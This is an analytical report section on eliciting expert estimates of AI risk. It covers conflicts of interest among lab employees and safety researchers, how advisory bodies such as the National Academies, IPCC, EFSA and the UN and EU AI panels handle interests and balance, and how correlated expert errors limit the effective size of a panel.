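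This reading fits some of the evidence better than the rest. An employee risks little by signing a statement that their chief executive has also signed, and the statement calls for action by governments, not by any one company. Resigning is expensive, and it is hard to see how Anthropic gains when a senior employee says it has no plan for the central safety problem. Coxon and Hubinger were probably sincere, but they could still be wrong, and Hubinger's job, like that of a safety researcher at a nonprofit, exists because people think the risk is serious.

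The people who spoke out are not a random sample of lab employees, because nobody invited employees at random and recorded how many declined. If the companies had 20,000 employees between them, for example, 1,224 signatures would represent about 6%. The other 94% may have disagreed, agreed but feared for their jobs, or never seen the statement.

Public attention is also selective. Journalists reported Coxon's resignation because it was dramatic, but they rarely write about an engineer who thinks the risk is 0.1% and stays in the job. Endorsements by well-known people are selective too. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) describes support for Coxon's warning from Paul Christiano, who had already worried about AI for years.

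Neither a signature on the July statement nor support for slowing AI development can be converted into a risk estimate. The events of 2026 show that lab employees do not always play down risk, but they do not provide an average estimate for organizers to tabulate.

### Remedies and what they cost

Organizers have at least seven ways to handle panelists with a stake, and most of them cost some information.

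| Remedy | Main benefit | Cost in information |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Removes the group's bias | Loses everything that only the group knows |
| Disclosure | Lets readers judge each panelist's interests | Very little, unless people decline to join because of it |
| Cap on seats | Limits the group's effect on a pooled figure | Some specialists, if the cap is low |
| Separate reporting | Shows whether groups disagree | None, but figures for small groups are unreliable and may identify people |
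| Anonymity | Reduces pressure from employers and colleagues | Readers cannot check who gave which answer |
| Rewards for accuracy | Give panelists a reason to be honest and careful | Questions about the distant future, if organizers choose ones they can score |
| Giving evidence without voting | Keeps insiders' facts but not their estimates | Judgements that insiders can't explain or may not disclose |

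Excluding people who work at frontier AI companies is popular because it is simple. Q16 PBC's *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment* recruits independent volunteers to judge how capable AI has become, on the grounds that the heads of frontier labs have a clear conflict of interest. But people who volunteer for such a project tend to care about AI safety already, so leaving out the labs does not make a panel neutral.

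Excluding company employees from a large panel also achieves little. Even if the 20 employees of leading companies on the Longitudinal Panel had given the 20 highest answers of all 339 experts, removing them would shift the median only to what had been the 47th percentile. Excluding them would matter much more on a committee of 12, where two or three insiders could steer the discussion. A cap on their number would likewise have little effect on a large panel's median, but it is worth having on a small panel or wherever organizers publish a mean.

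Disclosing conflicts of interest is easy, but it can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they knew their incentive would be disclosed, and people did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure still helps analysts test whether panelists with shares in AI companies answer differently, as long as organizers ask about shares and funding as well as employers.

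On a large panel, reporting lab employees' forecasts separately gives the most benefit for the effort. It would have shown whether the Longitudinal Panel's lab employees agreed with the other industry experts. Its main conflict is with anonymity, because an employer can learn a good deal about four employees' views from their published median. Organizers can reduce this problem by combining several labs into one group. Field and colleagues went further in their interviews, replacing names and employers with general descriptions and letting participants review their quotations before publication.

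Rewards for accuracy work well only on questions that resolve soon, and a modest prize may not outweigh a panelist's valuable shares. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also recommend hypothetical bets. If a panelist says there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist by 2035, the organizer asks whether they would rather win an imaginary $100 if AGI arrives before 2035 or if it arrives after. A panelist who considers the two equally likely should have no preference. Most experts do have one, and it is easy to persuade them to adjust the date until the preference disappears.

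This technique is much less useful for extinction. Nobody could collect winnings after humanity died out, so even a panelist who thought extinction likely would prefer to bet against it.

A panel can separate insiders' knowledge from their interests by having them give evidence without voting. Lab employees could describe unreleased models and failed safeguards, and other panelists would then make the estimates. Lifland and colleagues' revision shows that outsiders can use inside information. Field proposes two ways for the US government to obtain it: public hearings at which chief executives and senior researchers testify under oath, and regular anonymous interviews with lab researchers. The oath deters lying, but witnesses at a public hearing speak in front of their employers and investors. Anonymous interviews allow more candour, though nobody outside can check what a researcher says.

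Letting insiders testify but not vote is the remedy that confidentiality weakens most. An employee who has seen an unreleased model may be free to raise a probability from 5% to 15% but not to explain why. The panel would learn part of what the employee knows from their vote, but none of it from their testimony. Witnesses can also mislead a panel by choosing which facts to mention. A sensible compromise is to hear insiders' evidence, collect their forecasts anonymously, and publish those forecasts separately from the rest of the panel's.

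Safety researchers, academics with competing projects and anyone funded by the panel's sponsor should follow the same rules as lab employees. On the Longitudinal Panel, people with ties to effective altruism outnumbered lab employees by more than three to one. Taking the vote away from only lab employees would slightly increase the larger group's influence.

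## What scientific advisory bodies require on interests and balance

Official science committees had to deal with members who had a stake in their conclusions long before anyone surveyed experts on AI risk. Under their rules, a conflict of interest normally disqualifies a person, but a known opinion does not, as long as other members hold different ones. A toxicologist who owns shares in a pesticide maker would usually have to sell them or stay off a committee on pesticides. One who has argued for years that a pesticide is harmless could serve alongside a colleague who thinks it causes cancer.

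### Where the line falls

The US National Academies, private institutions that advise the federal government on science, distinguished conflicts of interest from bias in their *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003). The policy treated an interest as conflicting only if the committee's work could directly affect it, and such interests were ordinarily financial. It treated strong opinions and professional loyalties only as possible sources of bias, and accepted that a competent committee often needs members with a range of potential biases. It excluded people for their opinions only if they were so committed to a position that they would not consider contrary evidence, or would reasonably seem unwilling to.

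The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted a very similar definition in 2011. Its policy adds that holding a view one believes to be correct is not a conflict of interest if one does not stand to gain from it personally.

Advisory bodies treat opinions differently from financial interests because anyone who knows a subject well has opinions about it, and argument can expose the mistaken ones. Appointing a second member with the opposite financial interest does not make the first one more honest. Financial interests are also easier to check than convictions. The drawback is that a member with firm beliefs and no shares may distort a committee's conclusions more than an open-minded member who owns a few.

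Interests are hard to separate from viewpoints when people's livelihoods depend on their viewpoint. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* objects to the provisional membership of a committee on whether medical research still needs monkeys and other primates. Ten of the 13 members had used animals in research. Only three had expertise in the alternatives, and two of those three also used animals. A finding against primate research would threaten the animal researchers' work even if they owned no shares in an affected company. AI safety researchers who depend on donors worried about AI are in much the same position.

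### American committees

In 1997, Congress set legal rules on both interests and balance for committees of the Academies that advise federal agencies. The Academies must publish the names and short biographies of the people they plan to appoint and let the public comment, before the appointments if possible. They have usually posted a provisional list for 20 days. They must also try to keep out anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, unless they judge the conflict unavoidable and disclose it promptly and publicly.

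Outside groups have repeatedly accused the Academies of applying these rules badly. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an advocacy group, reviewed Academies committees and found serious breaches of both the ban on conflicts and the duty of balance. BioEdge's *National Academies respond to conflict of interest claims* describes an independent review of a report on genetically engineered crops, which found that six of the 20 committee members had reportable financial conflicts and that the report disclosed none of them.

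Taylor reports in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that in 2017 the Academies began printing members' conflicts of interest in their reports. The Academies adopted a new policy in September 2021, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argues that it too is inadequate because it still lets people with problematic interests serve (POGO, 2021).

Committees that federal agencies set up themselves come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The act requires their membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions, but it does not define fair balance or set quotas. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Advancing Scientific Integrity Through Federal Advisory Committees* counts more than 1,000 advisory panels and notes that agencies differ in how they apply the act's requirements on openness and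 public participation.

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees to be "fairly balanced", but enforcement is weak. Agencies write their own plans for achieving balance, and the General Services Administration, which oversees the system, cannot veto members. Critics of a committee's membership can sue, but courts disagree about whether "fairly balanced" is precise enough for a judge to apply. In 2008 a federal appeals court in California refused to decide whether a trade committee needed a public health representative, because the act gave it no standard to use. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that a Justice Department commission on policing had broken the act, since all its members came from law enforcement. The judge later made the department print a notice about the breach in the commission's report.

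Conflict rules also depend on a member's official role. Independent experts fall under federal ethics law, but "representatives" who speak for an industry or another group do not, because they are expected to take sides. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies were appointing ordinary experts as representatives, which exempted those experts from the conflict checks.

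### Climate, cancer and food safety

The IPCC puts more emphasis on geography. It divides the 34 seats on its bureau, the group that oversees its assessments, among six world regions. Governments and other organizations nominate authors, and the bureau has to consider region, gender, scientific viewpoint and the mix of newcomers and veterans when it chooses among them. Authors disclose their interests to the IPCC in confidence, so outsiders cannot check how well it handles them.

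Working groups at the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, decide how strong the evidence is that a substance causes cancer. Experts with a conflict of interest can serve as "invited specialists". They can answer the group's questions and join its discussions, but cannot draft text on the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. Companies can send observers, who also have no part in the decision.

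This category also covers people with ties to nonprofits. When the agency evaluated the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, the invited specialist was Christopher Portier, a former US government scientist who was working part-time for an environmental campaign group. The agency treated his nonprofit salary as a reason to withhold a vote, though most conflict rules focus on company money.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) screens experts before and after it appoints them. EFSA's *Trusted science* explains that the authority's legal staff check each expert's declaration of interests and decide whether any interest is a conflict. Employees of the food industry and people with financial investments in it face unconditional restrictions. EFSA tightened its policy in 2024 and adopted new implementing rules in March 2025.

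How well such screening works depends on how a conflict of interest is defined. In 2017 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 46% of EFSA's panel experts as having financial conflicts, though all of them had passed EFSA's own checks. EFSA compared each expert's interests with the work of their particular panel, while the campaigners compared them with everything EFSA regulates. The organizers of an AI study would face the same choice. A researcher who consults for a chip company would have no conflict on a question about AI-designed pathogens if the organizers judged each question separately, but would have one if they considered the AI industry as a whole.

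### Whether financial ties change conclusions

The best data come from committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs, because members vote in public and report their financial ties. In a 2006 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members stepped aside. When the researchers excluded the votes of members with conflicts, the margin became less favourable to the drug in most meetings, but the majority vote never changed.

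In a 2014 *Milbank Quarterly* paper, Genevieve Pham-Kanter analyzed a much larger set of 15,739 votes, cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter grouped members by their ties and compared each group's odds of voting for the drug's maker (the sponsor) with the odds for members without ties. The last column of the table converts the results into percentages for a drug that 60% of members without ties support.

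| Member's financial ties | Odds relative to members with no ties | Share voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (could be chance) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

Ties to a single company seem to matter, especially when they are close. Members with ties to several rival companies voted much like members with none, perhaps because their competing interests offset each other. But the study could not establish that money changed anyone's vote. A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drugs, just as frontier labs may attract people who already believe in powerful AI.

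A 2020 meta-analysis in the *BMJ* by Camilla Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled four studies of 629 advisory committee reports. Favourable recommendations were 1.2 times as common where there were financial conflicts of interest. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 1.45, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to an increase of almost half. When the researchers added clinical guidelines, opinion pieces and review articles, the ratio was 1.26, and chance was no longer a plausible explanation.

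This research measures how people with ties behave when the rules let them take part, but it doesn't directly test any conflict rule. Testing a rule would require comparing similar committees with and without it, or the same committees before and after a change. If members with ties are only slightly more favourable than others, even a perfectly enforced ban would usually not change a committee's decision.

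Conflict rules are also meant to make people more willing to accept a panel's conclusions, an effect that voting studies cannot measure. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report "however competent a panel may be". A rule that increases acceptance can be worth having even if it doesn't change the conclusions.

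### Three official AI bodies

By late 2026 three international bodies were assessing AI risk for governments, each with a different approach to company staff.

| | UN scientific panel | EU scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 60 | Over 100 contributors, including advisers from about 30 countries and organizations |
| Who chooses them | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission, after an open call | Governments nominate advisers, and the chair selects writers |
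| National limits | Two per nationality | Three per country, and four-fifths from the EU and its close partners | One adviser per country or organization |
| Staff of AI companies | Can be members if they disclose their interests | Cannot be members | Can comment on drafts |

**The United Nations.** The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to publish a yearly assessment of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join.

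According to the panel's FAQ, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the UN chose 19 women and 21 men. Desmarais (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

The UN's *Panel Members* lists employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, so at least an eighth of the members work for large companies that develop or sell AI. Others have founded or run smaller technology firms. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a group of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments from every bloc wanted to protect the panel from the technology industry. Oweke doubts that this is possible when four members work mainly for large American technology companies.

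The nationality limit is less strict than it looks. Only two members are listed as American, but eight hold posts at American universities, including a Senegalese and a Latvian researcher, both at Princeton. Tech Policy Press's *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* argues, by contrast, that limits on nationality and affiliation could exclude outstanding candidates.

Outsiders know little about how the UN manages conflicts of interest on its AI panel. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, writes that officials assessed candidates' declarations of interests before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal (standing aside from a particular matter). But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel's first report, in July 2026, came with no individual declarations. The report named its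 funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish every member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does, and to set up a standing committee on conflicts with clear rules for recusal. They do not treat the missing information as evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

Tucker and colleagues also criticize how the report handles viewpoints. The report presents a broad consensus with only the caveat that no member endorses every point, so readers cannot tell who disagreed or about what. It covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI more than the everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, and that without a published method for choosing topics, readers cannot tell whether it reflects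 the evidence or the membership.

In September, Byline Times' *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026) reported on the UN panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. The General Assembly had left the panel to write its own procedures because governments could not agree on detailed ones. By contrast, the IPCC's member governments set its conflict-of-interest policy.

The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, during their two-year term, from working for a company that provides AI systems or models, or from having a contract with such a company if the contract could affect their independence. Members must declare any other interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant interests of close family. The European Commission publishes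 these declarations and can dismiss members who break the rules.

An earlier draft of the rule required experts to have no conflicts of interest at all, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from AI providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The final rule does not bar former employees of providers, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. It also does not bar people whose salaries come from donors concerned about AI risk.

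The Commission filled all 60 seats despite the ban, mostly with academics. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists 49 members from the EU, Norway and Iceland and 11 from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum for that group. Industry has seats on a separate 174-member advisory forum, alongside academics and civil society groups, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts* (2026).

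Members' independence matters more on this panel because their votes have legal consequences. A simple majority can formally alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission can then demand information from the company, evaluate the model or impose further obligations.

Governments that attended a 2023 summit in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, chaired it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated one adviser. The advisers gave only technical feedback, while the independent experts who produced the report had full discretion over its content.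 Companies have had a similar role, with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among the industry reviewers named in the January 2025 edition.

A government's nominee may have interests of their own. The UK government's July 2025 list of advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* includes Canada's chief science adviser. According to the list, advisers have the job of promoting the report's findings in their own countries. An official from a country that hopes to attract AI companies could have as much reason to soften the report's wording as a company reviewer.

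The three bodies are less independent of each other than their separate founding rules suggest. As Kahl notes, Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. The British government, which runs the report's secretariat, gave a research grant of up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded. Kahl alleges no wrongdoing. The concern is that each institution checks an expert's interests against its own decisions, but none has to examine how the expert's roles interact.

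### What organizers of an elicitation can borrow

Some of these rules are easier to apply in an elicitation than in a committee. A committee has to recuse a member before they influence the text, because their influence can't be removed afterwards. In an elicitation, organizers can include everyone and then recalculate the result without the people who have a particular interest, as Lurie and colleagues did with FDA votes. Organizers can do this for each kind of interest and publish every result. Answers can stay anonymous to readers, but organizers need to know who gave each one.

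Comparing the results with and without a panelist's estimate is less effective in a Delphi study, because removing the estimate does not undo the effect of that panelist's arguments on others. Organizers should therefore make the same comparison with the first-round answers.

Recusal also makes sense for individual questions. Epoch AI asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its rating of certain risks from its models. An OpenAI employee might already know the answer or help to decide it, so organizers should treat their response as inside information and leave it out of the pooled forecast. The National Academies apply a similar test, under which an interest is a conflict only if the committee's work could directly affect it. A question about extinction by 2100 would rarely meet that test.

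The drug studies give a rough idea of how far interests might shift a result. Suppose every panel member would put the risk at 5% without a stake in the answer, but a fifth of them have a stake that lowers their odds. If it lowers them by the factor of 1.49 that Pham-Kanter found for members with ties only to the sponsor, pooling the panel's estimates by the geometric mean of odds gives 4.6%. With the factor of 4.97 for advisory board members, it gives 3.7%. Voting on a drug differs from estimating the probability of a catastrophe, so these figures indicate only the rough size of the effect. Both shifts are smaller than the two- to eightfold differences between groups of experts who answered the same question, so an organizer who screens carefully for shares but recruits everyone at a safety summit has left the larger problem unaddressed.

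Ties to several frontier labs probably do not offset each other the way ties to rival drug companies may on drug committees. A drug's approval helps one company and hurts another, whereas strict regulation or public alarm could hurt all the labs, even though they compete. A consultant who works for five labs may therefore be no more neutral than an employee of one.

The duty of balance is also hard to apply to panels that estimate AI risk. An advisory committee can leave "fairly balanced" undefined because its report can describe several positions, but an organizer who publishes one average has to give each camp an exact weight. The rule is more useful for checking which arguments a panel is missing. Organizers could post a provisional list of panelists and invite comments, as the National Academies do, without revealing anyone's answers.

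A strict ban on interests would do the most damage. About 22% of the experts on the Longitudinal Panel came from industry, and 28% of those who answered its first survey worked on AI safety or had other ties to effective altruism. Excluding both groups would remove between 28% and 50% of the panel, depending on how much they overlap. Well over 100 people would remain, but none would work at a frontier lab or on AI safety. The same rule might exclude almost everyone from a panel of 20 specialists in loss of control.

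The EU kept out current company staff but admitted former employees and safety researchers. Its experience suggests that this narrower ban can work, at least for a body that can advertise across a continent and pay members for some of their work. In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested a compromise for the UN, which would create an industry advisory council and allow no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group. A similar cap would suit a small panel that discusses its answers.

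Organizers of a large anonymous survey have less need for a cap or a ban, but they can still use one disclosure form for both companies and nonprofits and publish how many panelists have each kind of interest. If they exclude someone, or keep someone their own rules would exclude, they should publish the reason, as the National Academies must when they appoint an expert with an unavoidable conflict.

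## How many experts are enough when their judgments are correlated

Averaging experts' estimates reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share, so a panel of hundreds may be only slightly more accurate than a panel of ten.

### The variance of an average

Suppose *n* experts forecast the same quantity, and none tends to be too high or too low. Each expert's error has variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two experts' errors have correlation *r*. One expert's error gives no clue to another's if *r* is 0, and all the errors are identical if *r* is 1.

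To find the variance of the average forecast, add up the variances and covariances of all the errors and divide by *n*². There are *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ², counting each pair of experts twice:

variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = *r*σ² + (1 − *r*)σ²/*n*

The term *r*σ² comes from the error that the experts share, and it stays the same however many experts join. The other term comes from their individual errors and shrinks towards zero as the panel grows.

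The average of *m* independent experts would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for *m* gives the effective panel size, the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the real panel:

effective panel size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As the number of experts *n* grows, the panel's effective size approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it, where *r* is the correlation between their judgments. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low".

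| Experts on the panel | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | None | 10 | 3.33 | 2 |

Suppose each expert's forecast of when AGI will arrive is typically wrong by 10 years, and the correlation between any two experts' errors, *r*, is 0.3. The average of 10 experts will typically be wrong by 6.1 years, and the average of 100 by 5.5 years. Recruiting 90 more people reduces the typical error by about six months. If the errors were independent, the same 90 people would reduce it from 3.2 years to 1 year.

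### Advice on panel size

In 1978 the psychologist Robin Hogarth calculated that groups of about 8 to 12 people predict nearly as well as larger ones, unless the average correlation between their opinions is below about 0.3. In 2010 Willy Aspinall, who has run expert panels on volcanoes and other hazards, suggested using 8 to 15 experts, based on experience rather than a formal test. The 107 panels described in *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) were similar in size, with an average of 11 experts.

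A panel reaches 90% of its maximum effective size when it has *n* = 9(1 − *r*)/*r* experts, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. That takes 9 experts if *r* is 0.5, 21 if it is 0.3 and 81 if it is 0.1. Organizers therefore have more reason to keep recruiting when their experts make very different mistakes.

Organizers could also ask each expert the same question in several ways and average the answers. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compares this with adding experts, for one kind of judgement, and finds that adding experts generally improves accuracy much more, though both have diminishing returns.

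Cooke is more sceptical that larger panels help. Among 40 of the larger panels, those with more experts tended to have larger percentage errors in their average forecasts but more reliable stated ranges from their members, though both relationships were weak. A few enormous errors dominated the averages, and one average forecast was wrong by eight orders of magnitude. The formula for effective size assumes that the errors have a stable variance, and such extreme answers can violate that assumption. A probability can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points, but one very high answer can still dominate the mean when the risk is tiny.

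How organizers combine experts' answers can matter far more than how many experts they ask. In a set of 49 panels, averaging the experts' best guesses produced a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Merging their full probability distributions with equal weights and taking the median reduced this to 3.8 times, and giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions reduced it to 2.2. Cooke concludes that people who want better forecasts should look for "better experts not bigger crowds". This advice is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because nobody has shown which test questions identify the better experts.

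### Why a different kind of expert adds more

Members of a camp usually share more of their reasoning, and so more of their mistakes, than members of different camps. If a panel has 100 experts from one camp and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, its effective size is about 2.

Suppose 50 of the 100 experts come from another camp. The correlation is still 0.5 within each camp but only 0.1 between them. The variances add up to 100σ², the 4,900 covariances within camps to 2,450σ², and the 5,000 covariances between camps to 500σ². Dividing the total of 3,050σ² by 100² gives a variance of 0.305σ². The effective size is 1/0.305, or about 3.3.

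Dividing the same 100 seats among more groups, with the same correlations, helps further.

| Groups | Experts in each | Effective panel size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 |

Ten people from ten different groups would have a larger effective size (5.3) than 100 people from four groups.

The advantage of recruiting from a second camp is clearest when organizers have one seat left to fill. A panel of ten experts from one camp has an effective size of 1.82. An eleventh from the same camp raises it to 1.83, while one from the other camp raises it to 2.09, more than any number of additional experts from the original camp could achieve. The expert from the other camp could have a typical error nearly two and a half times as large as the others' and still add as much as another member of the original camp.

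In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu similarly report from Hogarth's work that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be more valuable than adding a more accurate one. This applies only to the precision of an average, and organizers may have good reasons not to average the estimates of opposed camps at all.

Job titles are a poor guide to who makes different mistakes. An error is the difference between a forecast and the truth, so two groups with the same average forecast have the same average error. The Longitudinal Panel's four professions barely differed on AI progress, so drawing members from all four did little to diversify the panel's errors on that subject. But the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts differed eightfold on extinction, so their average errors must differ too.

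### Where the correlation comes from

Broomell and Budescu quote earlier researchers who attribute correlation between experts' judgments to common data, similar training and exposure to other experts' opinions. All three apply to people who study AI risk.

Many in the concerned camp learned the case for worry from the same few works, such as Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If an influential argument has a flaw, everyone who found it persuasive may overestimate the risk. Sceptics can also share a mistake, for instance by all relying on the rule of thumb that predictions of doom usually fail.

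Shared employers and funders add to the overlap among experts. Many of the Longitudinal Panel's policy experts, for example, are colleagues. Open Philanthropy has funded a good deal of AI safety research and panels that estimate the risk, so researchers at separate institutions may owe their jobs to the same foundation's view of which questions matter. These researchers also meet at the same conferences and recommend each other to organizers.

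Published estimates can also make experts' answers more similar. A researcher with no method for calculating the probability of extinction may start from a number they have seen, such as the 5% median from the Expert Survey. If they then report a number close to 5%, the next survey will appear to confirm the last one.

Even experts who use different evidence can make the same mistakes. Broomell and Budescu model an estimate as a weighted average of several indicators plus random noise, and find that the correlation between the indicators is central to the correlation between the experts. Suppose one expert looks only at AI test scores and another only at spending on computing power. If those indicators have a correlation of 0.8, the experts' estimates will too, apart from the effect of noise. Noise lowers the correlation, so a low correlation may only mean that the experts are careless.

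Discussion can make each panelist more accurate while making their remaining errors more alike. Suppose ten panelists start with a typical error of 10 years and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, and discussion reduces each panelist's typical error to 7.7 years but raises the correlation to 0.6. The typical error of their average then rises slightly, from 6.1 years to 6.2. This is another reason for organizers of a Delphi study to keep and publish the first-round answers.

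### Correlations in other fields

In other fields, experts' judgments are rarely close to independent. In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages of advertising the magazine would sell, using the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

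The advertising figure, at least, measures the correlation between forecasts rather than between their errors, which can exaggerate the problem. Two perfect forecasters would always agree, so their forecasts would have a correlation of 1 even though neither made any errors.

Cooke avoids this by working out where the true value fell in each expert's probability distribution. The 40 panels contained 698 experts, who answered 586 questions with known answers. The mean correlation between experts on this measure was 0.39. If we treat that as the correlation between their errors, a typical panel of 11 would have an effective size of 2.2, and no panel, however large, could have an effective size above 2.6. A similar rule of thumb in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, is that ten similar experts may provide as much information as two or three independent ones.

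AI models' judgments are correlated too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and found that their votes provided only about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.44. If the same correlation applied to forecasts of catastrophe, the four models on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard would be worth 1.7 independent forecasters, and the 241 models that Kauk questioned would be worth 2.3.

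Many analysts ignore the correlation between experts' judgments. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, notes that most mathematical methods for combining judgments assume that the experts are independent. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* recommends either training experts so that their opinions stay relatively independent or using methods that account for the dependence.

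Nobody can yet properly measure the correlation between experts' errors about AI catastrophe, because that requires a series of questions with known answers. Forecasts of AI progress are the nearest substitute. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median forecasts were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively. If the answer turns out to be six hours, all three medians will have been too low by 2.5 to 3 hours.

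Organizers could calculate correlations from dozens of such questions as they resolve, and these would be worth publishing. But they might not apply to forecasts of catastrophe. People who make different mistakes about next year's test scores could still share a false assumption about whether advanced AI will seek power. The correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 used above are therefore illustrations, and the true figure for AI risk could be lower or much higher.

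### Two ways to misread a large panel

Experts can disagree widely and still share an error, because a shared error moves every answer by the same amount in the same direction and does not change how far apart the answers are. Wide disagreement is therefore not proof that experts think independently. The variance of the answers around their own average is about (1 − *r*)σ², which measures only the individual part of the error.

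In the table, 100 experts give dates for AGI with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. Panels that disagree this much can differ greatly in accuracy.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of one expert | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 years | 0.8 years |
| 0.3 | 10 years | 5.5 years |
| 0.75 | 16.7 years | 14.5 years |

The Longitudinal Panel's forecasts for the FrontierMath test show how this can happen. The experts disagreed about what the top score would be by the end of 2030, and their median forecast was 75%. But more than three-quarters of them forecast a score below the one AI had already reached by September 2026.

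Agreement among experts is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Cooke found that experts whose ranges contained or missed the true answer on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges tended to be the more accurate members of a panel that was accurate as a whole, but the less accurate members of an inaccurate one. An organizer who doesn't know the answers can't tell which kind of panel they have.

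People also mistake a precise estimate of expert opinion for a precise estimate of the risk. In the 2023 Expert Survey, 1,321 people gave a mean extinction probability of 16.2%. Answers between 0% and 100% with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 37 percentage points, so the mean's margin of error is at most about 2 points. Another sample of the same kind of respondent would therefore probably give a similar mean, but the probability of extinction could still be outside the range of 14% to 18%.

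The Longitudinal Panel's data make the distinction clearer, because its members gave ranges as well as best guesses. For example, the median expert thought that AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, but gave a 25% chance that the figure would be below 9%. Murphy and colleagues combined the ranges into a single distribution for each question. Across the questions, 49% of the variation came from individual forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them.

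A panel ten times as large would measure both the disagreement among experts and each expert's own uncertainty more precisely, but there is no reason to expect either to shrink. Even if the experts resolved every disagreement and each remained as unsure as before, the combined distribution would still be 70% as wide, because the experts' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance and the square root of 0.49 is 0.7.

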